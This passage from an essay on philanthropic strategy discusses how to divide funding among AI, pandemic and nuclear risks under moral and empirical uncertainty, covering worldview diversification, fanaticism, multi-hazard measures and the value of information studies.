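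Another approach is to divide the budget among worldviews, which are sets of moral and factual beliefs that lead to different priorities. Coefficient Giving has long called its version of this "worldview diversification". The main argument for it is that one extreme view could otherwise determine how the whole budget is spent. For example, a donor might be 99 per cent confident in a moral view on which a malaria grant is worth 100 and an AI grant 10, and 1 per cent confident in a view on which the malaria grant is still worth 100 but the AI grant is worth 1,000,000. On average, the AI grant is worth about 10,000, so it ranks far above the malaria grant because of a view the donor thinks is almost certainly wrong.

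*Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) explains that averaging over moral theories in this way has the same problem of fanaticism as expected value. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) finds that choosing by the median theory avoids the problem completely, and that leaving out the most extreme theories before averaging avoids some of it. But the median can ignore a view that has 49 per cent of the donor's confidence, however much is at stake. Splitting the budget is a compromise, and in this example it would give 1 per cent to AI.

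Karnofsky's "cluster thinking" also limits how much one argument can count (quoted on the forum page for *The best cause will disappoint you*). A weakly supported claim that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than a claim that it is 10 times as promising.

Dividing the money makes most sense when moral views have no common unit of value. It makes less sense when people disagree only about probabilities, because probabilities can be averaged. Suppose AI risk is a tenth as tractable as pandemic or nuclear risk. At current spending, the next dollar then does the most good on pandemics according to Ord's figures, and on nuclear war according to the superforecasters'. Splitting the money between the two views would make the donor feel safer, but half of it would go to preventing nuclear war. If both sets of figures are equally credible, the next dollar does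 about 17 times as much good in expectation on pandemics as on nuclear war.

Funders can also choose measures that work against several hazards, so that they don't need to know which is the largest. Such a measure can be slightly less effective against each hazard than a specialised programme and still reduce total risk as much. One that cut the risks from AI, pandemics and nuclear war by the same percentage would match a programme aimed only at AI if that percentage were about 75 per cent of the programme's cut in AI risk on Ord's figures, or 82 per cent on the superforecasters'. Few measures come close, because most of those that help after a pandemic or nuclear war do little against AI. To match the AI programme, a measure that worked only against pandemics and nuclear war would have to cut those risks by almost three times the programme's percentage on Ord's figures, and four and a half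 times on the superforecasters'. General measures are best for governments, which can also count the benefits in ordinary disasters, and for funders who think AI risk is very hard to reduce.

Buying information first can be better than any of these if the answer could change the decision. Imagine that a budget spent on pandemics would remove 4 units of risk for certain. Spent on AI, it has a 30 per cent chance of removing 10 units and otherwise removes nothing, which is an average of 3. Without more information, the donor should choose pandemics. A perfect study would let the donor choose AI only when it works:

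0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 units

If results are proportional to spending, the study is worth up to 31 per cent of the budget. A study that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time is worth up to 18 per cent. A study that is right only 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing here, because even a favourable result would raise the expected gain from AI to only 3.9 units, and the donor would still choose pandemics.

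Information is especially valuable when many funders can use it. About $4 billion a year goes to the three hazards, counting philanthropy and 80,000 Hours' guesses about well-aimed government spending. A study that made this money just 1 per cent more effective would be worth $40 million a year. The most useful studies would measure what programmes achieve, since a two- or threefold difference in tractability could move AI out of first place. Another survey of extinction probabilities would probably help less, because months of argument barely changed forecasters' minds. But if dangerous AI may arrive within five years, a funder can't wait four years for a study's results and should pay for the research and the most promising safety work at the same time.
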